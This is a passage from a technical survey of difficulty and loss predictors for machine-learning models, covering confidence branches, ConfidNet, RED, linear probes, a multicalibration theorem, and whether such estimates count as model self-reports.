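DeVries and Taylor found that c often drifted to 1 for every input when the weight on the −log c penalty was fixed. They therefore set a budget β and adjust the weight during training so that the average of −log c stays near β. This keeps the confidence values spread out but also fixes their overall level. With β = 0.3, the geometric mean of c on the training data will be about e^(−0.3) = 0.74, whether the network is wrong on 2% of the images or on 30%. DeVries and Taylor report that any β from 0.1 to 1 worked about equally well for detecting unfamiliar images, although typical confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.37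 over that range. The confidence can therefore rank inputs well, but it needs a separate calibration step before anyone can read it as a probability.

Hints can also make the network worse at its main task, because the network can lower its loss by using them instead of learning a complicated boundary between classes. DeVries and Taylor reduced this problem by giving hints for only half of the training examples in each batch.

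#### Learning the order of losses

In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) wanted to choose which unlabeled images people should label next, a task called active learning that requires only ranking the images. Their "loss prediction module" is a small network that takes features from several hidden layers of the base model and outputs one predicted loss for each image.

They first tried to train the module with squared error, but it learned poorly. As the base model trains, its losses fall, and the module mostly followed this overall decline instead of learning which images had higher losses than others. Yoo and Kweon therefore compared images in pairs. For each pair, the module's loss is

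max(0, ξ − (predicted loss of the harder image − predicted loss of the easier image))

where the harder image is the one with the higher actual loss, and ξ is a margin that they set to 1. Suppose the fox photograph has a log loss of 1.61, and a daylight photograph of a deer has 0.05. If the module predicts 0.5 and 0.2, the gap is 0.3 and the pair's loss is 0.7. Training pushes the predictions apart until the gap is at least 1.

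Training uses the actual losses only to decide which of two images is harder. Adding 10 to every predicted loss would not change the training objective, so training does not push the predictions to match the actual losses.

On CIFAR-10, the module eventually put 91% of test pairs in the right order, compared with about 70% in object detection and 75% in human pose estimation. Guessing would give 50%. In active learning on CIFAR-10, the base model reached 91.0% accuracy when images were selected using the module, 90.6% using the entropy of the base model's own probabilities, and 87.6% at random. Entropy therefore provided most of the improvement over random selection without a trained predictor. The module had a larger advantage in pose estimation, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual losses, compared with 0.45 for entropy.

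Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and colleagues had the same trouble with squared error in *Loss Estimators Improve Model Generalization* (2021), where they trained a similar module alongside a classifier of skin lesions. With squared error, the module predicted roughly the average loss for every image, while the pairwise loss worked on new images. In both cases, the base model was still changing, so the losses the module had to predict changed too. ConfidNet successfully uses squared error with a frozen model, which suggests that these changing targets were a large part of the problem.

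A ranking loss can have an advantage even when the target doesn't change during training. *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020) points out that a predictor with a lower squared error can still put examples in the wrong order. For example, if two images have losses of 0.2 and 0.3, predictions of 0.26 and 0.24 are close but in the wrong order, while predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 are far off but correctly ordered. The paper replaces pairwise comparisons with a loss that compares a whole list of examples. This works well for active learning, but because it teaches the predictor only the order of examples, it is a bad choice for an ecologist who needs to know whether the error rate is 5% or 20%.

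Loss prediction modules are still in use. In 2025, Gollakota and colleagues cited Segment Anything, a popular model that outlines objects in images, as an example. One part of it predicts how well each outline overlaps the true one.

#### Effects on the base model

Joint training can change the base model. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that adding the loss module raised their classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives each type of lesion equal weight, from 73.1% to 77.9% on average over three runs. This makes the predictor harder to evaluate, because if the combined system rejects unfamiliar images more reliably, the reason may be a better classifier rather than a better estimate of difficulty. Their tests on unfamiliar images used the classifier's probabilities, not the module's output.

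Yoo and Kweon limited the difficulty predictor's influence on the base model by blocking the predictor's gradients from reaching it after 120 of the 200 training epochs on CIFAR-10. Training the predictor on a frozen base model avoids this influence entirely, since the base model gives the same answers with or without the predictor. This is also the only option for someone who can't retrain the base model.

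### Training on a frozen model

#### The probability of the correct class

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* introduced ConfidNet in 2019. ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that a trained classifier gives to the correct class, and its training leaves the classifier unchanged. The loss is the squared difference between ConfidNet's prediction and that probability. For example, if the classifier gives a photograph of a fox a probability of 0.2 for "fox" and 0.7 for another class, ConfidNet's target is 0.2.

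If the correct class has a probability above 1/2, no other class can have more, so the classifier must be right. If the correct class has a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have more, so the classifier must be wrong. Between these values, either is possible. With 182 species, the uncertain range runs from 0.0055 to 0.5, which includes the fox photograph. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* reports that on CIFAR-10, the correct-class probabilities for right and wrong answers overlap very little.

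The ideal outputs of ConfidNet and the HP-Net differ only in the direction of the scale, and neither is quite the probability that the classifier is right. Suppose the classifier gives one species 60% and another 40%, and both probabilities are accurate. The classifier is right 60% of the time, but ConfidNet's ideal output is the average probability given to the correct class, which is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. An ecologist who wants an error rate would have to rescale ConfidNet's output using labeled examples.

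The network is small. The 2019 version has five layers on top of the classifier's second-to-last layer, and *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* reports that adding more layers didn't help. A second stage of training copies the classifier's image-processing layers and fine-tunes the copy to predict confidence. On CIFAR-100, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve for errors from 72.7% to 73.7%.

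Using the full method instead of the classifier's largest probability raised the AUROC modestly, from 91.5% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve improved more where errors were rare, from 37.7% to 57.4% for a small network on MNIST.

#### Correcting the model's own confidence

A difficulty predictor that learns its score from scratch can do worse than the classifier confidence it is meant to replace. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) compared eight methods on 125 public datasets. When ranked by AUROC, with 1 the best, the classifier's largest class probability averaged 2.8 and ConfidNet, which learns its score from scratch, averaged 6.0.

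Their own method, RED, had an average rank of 1.7. It predicts a correction to the model's confidence:

target = (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong) − largest probability

The target is −0.7 for the fox photograph and 0.3 for a photograph that the model labeled correctly with the same confidence of 0.7. If the model mislabels 40% of photographs at this confidence, the average target is 0.4 × (−0.7) + 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.1. RED adds this to 0.7 and gets a confidence of 0.6.

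RED uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the correction for a new input from the corrections for similar training examples and measures how uncertain that estimate is. Gaussian processes suit small datasets, while ConfidNet was designed for images and has many more weights to fit, so the comparison probably favors RED. The comparison still shows that a learned predictor isn't necessarily an improvement. Starting from the model's confidence is a sensible precaution, because the predictor then has to learn only where that confidence is wrong.

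#### Linear probes

Probes on frozen language models are common in work from 2026. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability:

predicted difficulty = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. The usual loss is cross-entropy. Such a probe has only one weight per activation and can give its estimate before the model writes an answer.

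Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on the language model's own successes and failures. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead trained a probe on the difficulty labels of the MATH dataset, which run from 1 to 5. They used only the easiest and hardest levels because they considered the labels in between less clear. The training procedure is almost the same, but this probe estimates the dataset's difficulty rating rather than the model's chance of error.

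Yoon and colleagues use the probe to decide how many answers to sample. If a problem's predicted difficulty is below the average for its dataset, the model answers once. Otherwise it keeps sampling until recent answers agree well enough. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B sampled an average of 6.7 answers per problem and got 69.6% right, compared with 66.7% for a majority vote over 40 answers. On the 30 AIME 2025 problems, it averaged 26.2 answers per problem and got four right, compared with five for the majority vote.

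Because the threshold is an average, the probe has to rank problems well, but its outputs don't have to be calibrated. This helps on a new dataset, where the outputs may all be too high or too low. It also means that some problems get a single answer even if the whole dataset is very hard for the model.

### What the predictor receives

Gollakota and colleagues sort loss predictors by their inputs. The most limited predictors receive only the base model's output. Others also receive the original input, the base model's internal activations, or features from an outside source, such as another neural network or a human expert. *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression* (Yu, Franchi and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes add-on networks that may use the base model's input, output or features.

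A predictor that receives only the model's output can correct the scale of its confidence, but it must give a day and a night photograph the same estimate if the model's probabilities are the same. A predictor that also receives the image can distinguish them. The activations contain no information that wasn't in the image, since the base model computed them from it, but a predictor that receives them doesn't have to learn the same features from a much smaller set of examples. Features from other sources can add information. For example, a hospital that uses a finished X-ray model may also have the patient's medical history.

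The table compares the methods, using the fox photograph as the example. "None" in the last column means the base model's answers stay the same.

| Method | Input to the predictor | Target for the fox photograph | Effect on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out recipe | Image, activations or both | 1 for an error, or a log loss of 1.61 | None |
| HP-Net | Image | 0.8 | Hardness scores weight its training loss |
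| Confidence branch | A late layer | No fixed target; depends on the price of hints | Gradients reach it throughout training |
| Loss prediction module | Several hidden layers | Any output at least 1 above that for an easier image | Gradients reach it for part of training |
| ConfidNet | A late layer, then a copy of the image-processing layers | 0.2 | None |
| RED | Input and output probabilities | −0.7 | None |
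| Linear probe for errors | Activations | 1 | None |

### Too few mistakes to learn from

A difficulty predictor has fewer mistakes to learn from when the base model is more accurate. A base model with 99% accuracy makes about 100 mistakes on 10,000 held-out examples, and these may have many different causes. Holding out more data would provide more mistakes but leave less data for training the base model.

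*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* compared training ConfidNet on the classifier's own training data with training it on a held-out 10%. For a small network on MNIST, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 57.3% with the training data to 33.4% with the held-out data. On CIFAR-10, it fell only from 49.9% to 48.9%. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier made many mistakes on held-out images, it rose slightly, from 73.7% to 73.9%.

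A difficulty predictor trained on the model's own training data can learn which images are relatively hard and still underestimate how often the model fails. The precision-recall curve doesn't detect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores, so a good curve doesn't show that held-out data is unnecessary. A reasonable compromise is to train the predictor on the larger training set and then correct its scale with a small held-out set, since estimating one or two scaling factors requires far fewer examples of the model's mistakes than training a network.

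#### More informative targets

Another remedy is to learn from the correct answers as well. With a right-or-wrong target, a correct answer with a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.99. ConfidNet's target distinguishes them, so barely correct answers also help show where the classifier is weak. Replacing this target with right-or-wrong labels lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 49.9% to 48.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 50.5% to 49.0% on CamVid, a set of road scenes.

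Scholz and colleagues get a similar benefit from their loss threshold. A wrong answer always has a log loss above 0.69, because the correct class must have a probability below one half. Their threshold of 0.1 therefore counts every wrong answer as a positive example, along with every correct answer whose probability was below about 0.90. On the clothing test set, this increased the share of positive examples from 12% to 32%. However, the predictor also learns to reject these less confident correct answers, which helps to explain the 2,721 correct labels it rejected.

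When the base model predicts a quantity, such as the distance to each point in a scene, its errors are hard to train on because most are small and a few are very large. Yu and colleagues sort the errors by size and divide them into groups with equal numbers of errors, so the predictor has as many examples of the worst group as of the best. The groups record only the order of the errors, which prevents a few huge ones from dominating but discards their size.

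#### Harder examples and different weights

DeVries and Taylor crop and flip the training images and cover parts of them, so that the network keeps misclassifying some. They found that when the network made too few mistakes, the confidence branch began to give low confidence to easy images. But mistakes on altered images may differ from natural ones, so a predictor that has learned to recognize covered animals may be no better at recognizing a confusing species.

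Repeating the base model's mistakes in the training data, or giving them more weight, changes what the predictor's output means. Suppose the base model is wrong on 2% of examples, and each mistake counts 49 times so that right and wrong answers have equal total weight. An input with a true error rate of 10% has odds of error of 1 to 9. The weighting multiplies these odds by 49, so the ideal output becomes 84%. Dividing the output's odds by 49 restores the correct rate.

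Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, studied the shortage on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained predictors with cross-entropy, ConfidNet's loss, and focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the predictor already gets right. All three kinds accepted almost every answer, including the wrong ones.

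Their alternative, the steep slope loss, limits how much any one example can contribute. The predictor outputs a score z, which should be positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. For a wrong answer, the loss is

exp(αz / (1 + |z|)) − exp(−α)

This rises from 0 when z is very negative to exp(α) − exp(−α) when z is very positive. The loss for right answers is the mirror image, with its own value of α. (The signs here follow the paper's description, but its printed formula reverses them.) A larger α for wrong answers increases the penalty for accepting a mistake. Luo and colleagues report that this loss separates right from wrong answers better than the other three.

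The evidence that the other losses fail is weaker than it looks. Luo and colleagues count an answer as trustworthy if its score is above 0.5. The classifier in their example was right on about 84% of the images, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor might score few images below 0.5. For ConfidNet's loss, an answer counts as untrustworthy only if the predicted probability of the correct class is below 1/1,000. A predictor could fail both tests and still rank the wrong answers as the riskiest. Luo and colleagues also trained their predictors on the ImageNet training set, which the classifiers had already learned, so the examples contained too few mistakes.

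## When a difficulty predictor can improve on the model's own confidence

A difficulty predictor needs labeled data and computing time, while the model's own probabilities already imply an estimate of the loss. Gollakota and colleagues showed that the predictor can improve on this estimate only if the model's probabilities are wrong, on average, for some group of inputs that the predictor can recognize. With one exception, whenever such a group exists, some predictor can do better than the model's own confidence.

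Their proof covers yes-or-no questions. Suppose, then, that the base model only has to decide whether a camera-trap photograph contains an animal. (Many don't, because moving branches also trigger the cameras.)

### The self-entropy estimate

Gollakota and colleagues use the name "self-entropy" for the loss that a model's own probability implies. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, the self-entropy estimate is

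S = p × (loss if the answer is yes) + (1 − p) × (loss if the answer is no)

We can calculate a model's expected loss from its own probabilities. For squared loss on a binary outcome, it is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. For log loss, it is the entropy of those probabilities. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, it is one minus the largest probability.

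The advantage of a difficulty predictor is the amount by which it reduces the squared error in predicting the recorded losses:

advantage = average of (L − S)² − average of (L − G)²

where L is the recorded loss and G is the difficulty predictor's estimate of it. If the base model also uses squared loss, there are two squares involved. L is the squared error of the base model's probability, and (L − G)² is the squared error of a prediction of L.

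### A model that is right only on average

Suppose half the photographs were taken during the day (group A) and half at night (group B). The model outputs 0.7 for all of them, but 90% of the day photographs contain an animal and only 50% of the night ones do.

| | Day (A) | Night (B) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of an animal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| True share with an animal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
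| Self-entropy estimate | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| True expected squared loss | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The squared loss is 0.09 if there is an animal and 0.49 if there isn't. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13 by day and 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29 by night.

The model is calibrated, since 70% of the photographs it gives a probability of 0.7 contain an animal. Its self-entropy estimate is also right on average. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) uses "no surprises" to describe the guarantee that people who act on a calibrated model's probabilities will on average incur the loss those probabilities imply. But the self-entropy estimate is 0.08 too high for every daytime photograph and 0.08 too low for every nighttime one.

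A difficulty predictor that can distinguish day from night can output 0.13 and 0.29. This removes an error of 0.08 in each group, which lowers the squared error by 0.08² = 0.0064, or about 19% of the self-entropy estimate's 0.0336. The remaining error arises because the time of day alone doesn't determine which photographs contain an animal.

### Why an advantage requires miscalibration

A model is multicalibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies overall and within each of many groups, which may overlap. The idea comes from research on fairness. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a predictor that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history. Because there are few such patients, the predictor's errors on them hardly affect its overall calibration error.

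To measure such failures, Gollakota and colleagues give each input a weight c between −1 and 1, which may depend on anything the difficulty predictor receives. They then average

c × (y − p)

over all inputs, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The multicalibration error is the largest size of this average for any weighting in a chosen set. For example, a weight of 1 for night photographs and 0 for day ones gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.1, so this weighting detects an error of 0.1. Ordinary calibration only ensures that the average is zero when the weights depend on p alone.

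#### From an advantage to a miscalibrated group

The first step is to rewrite the gap between the recorded loss and the self-entropy estimate. Let g(p) be the loss if the answer is yes minus the loss if it is no. Then

L − S = (y − p) × g(p)

For squared loss, g(p) = (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. At p = 0.7 this is −0.4, so a photograph with an animal has a gap of 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12. This agrees with 0.09 − 0.21.

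Next, let D = G − S be the correction that the difficulty predictor makes to the self-entropy estimate. Expanding the squares gives

advantage = average of (L − S)² − average of (L − S − D)²

= 2 × average of D(L − S) − average of D²

The last term can only reduce the advantage, so the average of D(L − S) must be at least half the advantage. Substituting the first formula gives

average of D × g(p) × (y − p) ≥ advantage / 2

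This is the multicalibration formula with the weights c = D × g(p), so any predictor with an advantage gives weights that reveal a multicalibration failure. In the example, D is −0.08 by day and 0.08 by night, so the weights are 0.032 and −0.032. With these weights, the miscalibration is 0.032 × 0.2 = 0.0064, which is more than the required 0.0032.

#### From a miscalibrated group to an advantage

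For the other direction, suppose that someone has found a correction D between −1 and 1 for which the average of D × g(p) × (y − p) is a positive number β. They can build a difficulty predictor by adding a scaled-down version of it to the self-entropy estimate:

G = S + βD

By the same expansion, its advantage is 2β² − β² × (average of D²). Since D² is at most 1, the advantage is at least β². If G falls below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearer limit can only help, because the proof assumes that all losses lie in that range. (Log loss can exceed 1, so it needs some extra care.)

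In the example, if D is −1 by day and 1 by night, then β is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and G equals the true expected loss, 0.13 by day and 0.29 by night.

RED, the method of Qiu and Miikkulainen, has much the same form.

#### The two-sided bound

Let F be a set of difficulty predictors, such as all linear probes on a certain layer. Let A(F) be the largest advantage of any predictor in F, and let M be the multicalibration error for the weights (G − S) × g(p), with G in F. Gollakota and colleagues prove that

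½ A(F) ≤ M ≤ √A(F′)

where F′ also contains every predictor that one gets by scaling the corrections of those in F by a factor between −1 and 1.

If M is 0.01, no predictor in F has an advantage above 0.02. If M is 0.1, some predictor in F′ has an advantage of at least 0.01. The bound is loose when M is small, because a failure of size M guarantees an advantage of only M². If F contains just the ideal predictor from the example, the three terms are 0.0032, 0.0064 and 0.08.

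The theorem applies separately to each kind of input a difficulty predictor may receive. A predictor that receives only the model's output can have an advantage only if the model fails ordinary calibration. One that also receives the photograph can exploit groups recognizable in the photograph, and a probe can exploit groups recognizable in the activations.

Multicalibration is therefore relative to a set of groups. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that an imperfect model nearly always fails on some group, namely the inputs it gets wrong. But identifying that group in advance would require knowing the right answers.

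An average can also hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose the model predicts a probability of 0.9 for a group that makes up 1% of inputs, and the true rate there is 0.5. The self-entropy estimate is 0.09, but the true expected loss is 0.41. A predictor that corrects this has an average advantage of only 0.01 × 0.32² ≈ 0.001 across all inputs, although its estimate for the group is more than four times the self-entropy estimate.

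### The blind spot at 0.5

The exception is a model that outputs 0.5, because its squared loss is 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no, which leaves nothing to predict. In the formulas, g(0.5) = 0, so miscalibration does not affect the result.

Suppose a model outputs 0.5 for every photograph, while 90% of the day photographs and 10% of the night ones contain an animal. The self-entropy estimate and the actual loss are both 0.25 for every photograph, so no difficulty predictor can improve on the estimate. But a model that distinguished day from night could reduce the average loss to 0.09. A model may therefore still have more to learn even when a difficulty predictor can't improve on the model's own confidence.

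The effect is gradual. Let b be the gap between the true rate in a group and the model's probability. For squared loss, the best possible advantage is

average of (1 − 2p)² × b²

while correcting the model's probabilities with the same information would reduce its own squared loss by

average of b²

Because (1 − 2p)² is at most 1, the correction improves the main prediction at least as much as it improves the difficulty estimate. In the first example, it improves the prediction by 0.04 and the difficulty estimate by 0.0064.

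The blind spot depends on the loss. Log loss also has it at 0.5, but if a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, g(p) is always 1 or −1, except in a tie. For example, a model that outputs 0.51 for every photograph will label them all "animal", which implies an error rate of 49%. With the shares from the last example, the true error rates are 10% by day and 90% by night. A predictor trained on right-or-wrong labels could learn this difference, but one trained on squared losses would find almost no difference, because those losses would all be between 0.24 and 0.26.

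### The dilemma for two-headed networks

Many networks have two heads on shared layers, a main head that gives the answer and a difficulty head that predicts the main head's loss. Gollakota and colleagues' theorem implies that the difficulty head can predict this loss much better than the main head's own probabilities do only if the main head is miscalibrated for groups that are recognizable from the shared layers. The main head could then improve its own predictions, because it receives the same information from those layers.

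The weights that reveal the failure can also be used to fix it, because adding a small multiple of them to the main head's probabilities reduces its squared loss. In the two-group example, the corrected probabilities are 0.9 by day and 0.5 by night, and the average squared loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17. The new self-entropy estimates, 0.09 by day and 0.25 by night, equal the true expected losses, so the difficulty head can no longer improve on them.

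This improves the probabilities but not necessarily the labels. The day photographs are labeled "animal" whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.9, and the labels on the night photographs are no better than a coin flip. The difference between improving probabilities and improving labels matters more when there are many classes. Suppose a predictor learns that the label "badger" is wrong for 60% of certain photographs. Its estimate is more accurate than that of a model that gives "badger" a probability of 0.7, but it may not indicate which other species is correct. Fully correcting the main head would require dividing the remaining probability among the other 181 species, while the difficulty head needs to learn only one number. A difficulty head can therefore still be the more practical way to find labels that are likely to be wrong when labeled data are scarce.

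Unlike a difficulty predictor, a corrected main head works for many losses. For example, two ecologists may weigh missed animals and false alarms differently. Each would need a separate difficulty predictor, but both could calculate self-entropy estimates from the same corrected probabilities. Gollakota and colleagues prove that if a model is multicalibrated for the weights that arise from a whole family of losses, no predictor in F has much advantage over the self-entropy estimate for any of them. They also give an algorithm that trains such a model for a broad family of smooth losses, provided the predictors in F can be learned efficiently.

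#### Evidence that the main head can often do the work

In 2023, *Towards Better Selective Classification* examined image classifiers with a separate selection head or an extra "abstain" output, which had been the best methods for selective prediction. Its experiments suggest that these methods did well because their training produced a better classifier, not because of the selection mechanism. Using the classifier's ordinary scores to choose which inputs to answer gave better results than using the selection head or abstain output.

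*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) shows that correcting the main output is practical on a large scale. Meta uses the paper's method, also called MCGrad, on hundreds of models. The method trains a set of decision trees to correct a finished model's probabilities, with the original features and the model's own output as inputs. The trees find miscalibrated groups without anyone having to list them. Correcting one group can disturb another, so the method repeats the process on the corrected probabilities until the loss on held-out data stops falling.

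The trees can use the same data as a difficulty predictor, but they learn to predict the answer instead of the loss. MCGrad improved the log loss on 88.7% of more than 120 Meta models and the expected calibration error on 86.0%. In live tests, it beat Platt scaling, which adjusts the probabilities with one simple curve, on 24 of 27 other models. The probabilities of working models can therefore often be improved, although these figures don't measure by how much. MCGrad also works when the base model is frozen, since it corrects the output without retraining the model.

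### Experiments on credit and bank-marketing data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theorem on two public datasets. In one, the base model predicts whether a credit-card customer will default on a payment. In the other, it predicts whether a bank's client will sign up for a deposit account after a marketing call. They defined 13 groups of people in the first and 15 in the second, using features such as occupation, education and gender.

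They trained six kinds of base model: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and small neural networks. For each, they trained four kinds of difficulty predictor on the squared loss, including a neural network with three hidden layers. Each predictor received the person's features and the base model's output. They measured multicalibration error as the calibration error of the worst group, using a version of ECE that smooths the data instead of sorting them into bins.

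Across the base models and kinds of difficulty predictor, the predictor's advantage over the model's own confidence was larger when the error in the worst group was higher. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, the advantage was also larger in groups where the base model was less well calibrated. This was surprising for decision trees, which Gollakota and colleagues had listed among the models that are usually well calibrated. For random forests, logistic regression and neural networks, the advantage was negligible, even within single groups.

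Since the theorem guarantees some relationship of this kind, the sizes are more informative than the direction. The neural networks, which were the base models most like those in the rest of the field, left almost nothing for a difficulty predictor to learn. But these were small networks trained on tables of personal data, and large image or language models may not behave the same way.

Hansen and colleagues, whose experimental design Gollakota and colleagues followed, ran a wider range of experiments. They tested multicalibration algorithms in more than 45,000 runs on five tabular, two image and two text datasets. On the tabular data, the algorithms didn't reduce the worst group's calibration error for simple neural networks, because ordinary training had already made it low. The algorithms sometimes helped large image and language models.

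This result can be consistent with the frequent gains at Meta because the two studies measured different things. Hansen and colleagues looked at the worst of 10 to 20 groups that they had defined in advance. Tax and colleagues used MCGrad, which searches for groups itself, and counted any improvement in overall loss. Hansen and colleagues also found that the algorithms they tested overfit easily and worked best with large amounts of data, which Meta has.

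### Experiments on image classifiers

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured the advantage for image classifiers on test images after each training epoch. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on 80% of the training images. They used the other 20% to train a small network that took the classifier's last hidden layer as input and predicted whether the classifier's label was wrong. The self-entropy estimate was one minus the classifier's largest class probability.

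The difficulty predictor's advantage over the model's own confidence hardly changed during training on CIFAR-10. For the ordinary classifier, it grew considerably on CIFAR-100 and even more on StanfordCars, a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's scores by one number before the softmax, did not prevent this growth, so the difficulty predictor was probably doing more than correcting the overall scale of the scores. For ensembles of five networks, the advantage stayed near its starting value on all three datasets.

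Rabanser and Papernot plotted only the change since the first epoch, so a constant advantage would appear as a flat line. With that reservation, the results suggest that a difficulty head helps more on tasks with many classes and few images of each. They also suggest that averaging several networks captures much of the same information, using about five times the compute.

The results may also depend on the held-out images. The theorem compares a model with the true frequencies, but a network that has nearly memorized its training images can be very overconfident on new ones. Only the difficulty predictor learned from the held-out 20%, so it had evidence about new images that the main head lacked. A fairer test of the dilemma would also use those images to correct the main head's probabilities.

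A classifier can be far from perfect at choosing which inputs to answer even when a difficulty predictor has no advantage over its own confidence. For example, a model that correctly gives every coin flip a 50% chance leaves no room for an advantage, but it can't tell which of its guesses will be right. Rabanser and Papernot's conclusion that a classifier chooses effectively perfectly when the predictor has no advantage is therefore too strong. Their supporting proof also omits a factor of one over the coverage (the fraction of inputs answered), so the bound should be ten times as large if the system answers only 10% of inputs. A large advantage doesn't guarantee better ranking either, since it may come only from correcting the scale of the model's confidence.

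### A stronger difficulty predictor

Whether a head can find groups that the base model has missed depends partly on how large the head is relative to the base model. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect little from a small head on a large network.

If a head with k nodes detects a miscalibration of size γ in a network with n nodes, attaching the head as a correction gives a network with about n + k nodes and a squared loss that is lower by at least γ². Squared loss can't fall below zero, so the lowest achievable loss can drop by that much only a limited number of times as networks grow. For most network sizes, then, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss for its size has no large miscalibration that a small head could detect. Błasiok and colleagues state this for a separate network that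 receives the input and the model's output. The same reasoning applies to a head that receives the hidden layers, because the network and head together still have about n + k nodes.

In the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues, the multicalibration error is at most √(α + ε) for all but (k + 2)/α network sizes, where ε is the gap between the network's loss and the lowest possible loss for its size. Under the two-sided bound, guaranteeing an advantage of at most 0.01 requires a multicalibration error of at most 0.005. For k = 1,000 and a perfectly trained network, that allows about 40 million exceptional sizes, so the theorem gives a firm guarantee only for extremely large networks. It also concerns what networks can represent, and they warn that it doesn't apply to any specific training algorithm. The CIFAR-100 results show that a small head can still improve on the confidence of a network trained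 in the usual way.

These limits don't apply to a difficulty predictor that is larger than the base model. A large network could recognize many groups of inputs that a small one confuses. It could usually also answer the original question better, so using it only to estimate difficulty would often be wasteful. But a company might reasonably run a large predictor once, on stored data, to find the kinds of input on which its small model fails.

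### Information the base model lacks

A difficulty predictor can also improve on the base model's confidence because it receives information the base model doesn't. Suppose a hospital uses a finished model that gives a probability of 0.7 to a certain kind of X-ray. Among these patients, the true rate is 90% for those with a particular medical history and 50% for the others. The numbers are the same as for the day and night photographs, but here retraining on X-rays alone could not separate the two groups. A predictor that also receives the medical history can improve on even the best possible X-ray model.

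The theorem still holds here, since the X-ray model isn't multicalibrated for groups defined by medical history. The dilemma also applies, in a weaker form. A hospital with the histories and enough recorded outcomes could use them to correct the diagnosis to 0.9 or 0.5, which would help doctors more than a warning that some diagnoses are less reliable.

### Outputs without probabilities

The theorem needs a self-entropy estimate for comparison, and some models don't provide one. For example, the overlap predictor in Segment Anything estimates the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover together.

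Even a correct probability for each pixel wouldn't determine the expected overlap. Suppose a model outlines 100 pixels that certainly belong to a dog, and leaves out another 100 that each have a 40% chance of belonging to it. If the uncertain pixels are independent of each other, about 40 of them will belong to the dog, and the overlap will be about 100/140 = 0.71. If they are all part of one object that either is or isn't the dog's tail, the overlap has a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 0.5, for an average of 0.8.

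A separate head for predicting overlap is therefore reasonable, and its success doesn't imply that the main output is miscalibrated. A separate head is similarly reasonable for networks that predict a single number, such as a distance, because that number doesn't indicate how large the error is likely to be. Written answers are a mixed case because a language model gives a probability to each possible next word, but as Rabanser and Papernot note, researchers haven't settled on how to turn the probabilities of a whole text into a score for deciding when to abstain.

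### One fixed distribution

All the averages in the theorem are over the same distribution of inputs and answers. A model that is multicalibrated for photographs from the old cameras may not be multicalibrated for photographs from the new ones, for instance if the shares of day and night photographs that contain an animal change. The theorem would then apply separately to the new photographs and guarantee that some predictor has an advantage there, outside the blind spot, but finding that predictor could require labeled photographs from the new cameras. The predictor trained on the old photographs may have a smaller advantage than before, or be worse than the model's own confidence.

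## Whether a learned difficulty estimate is a self-report

A difficulty predictor's output may come from inside the base model, like a patient's report of feeling faint, or from a separate network that never receives the model's activations, like a doctor's forecast that the patient will faint. The two estimates can be the same in either case, even though the patient's comes from sensations that the doctor doesn't have.

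### Four conditions

Four conditions help to distinguish a report by the model from an outside forecast about it:

- Internal reading: the predictor receives the model's internal states.
- Causal dependence: a change in the state that the estimate describes would change the estimate.
- Privileged access: the estimate uses information that an outside observer lacks.
- Influence: the estimate affects what the model says or does.

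A probe can estimate difficulty from a model's activations without its estimate depending causally on whether the model knows the answer. For example, it might detect that a question is about tennis, a subject on which the model often fails. If the model then learned the answer to this question, the probe's estimate could stay the same.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. A person feels their own hunger, while others have to infer it from the person's expressions, words or physiological measurements.

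*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets similar criteria for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must depend causally on that state, and the model must not simply infer the state from text it has already written. The paper also requires the description to be accurate, and the model to represent the state as its own before describing it. Accuracy isn't one of the four conditions here, because self-reports and outside forecasts can both be right or wrong.

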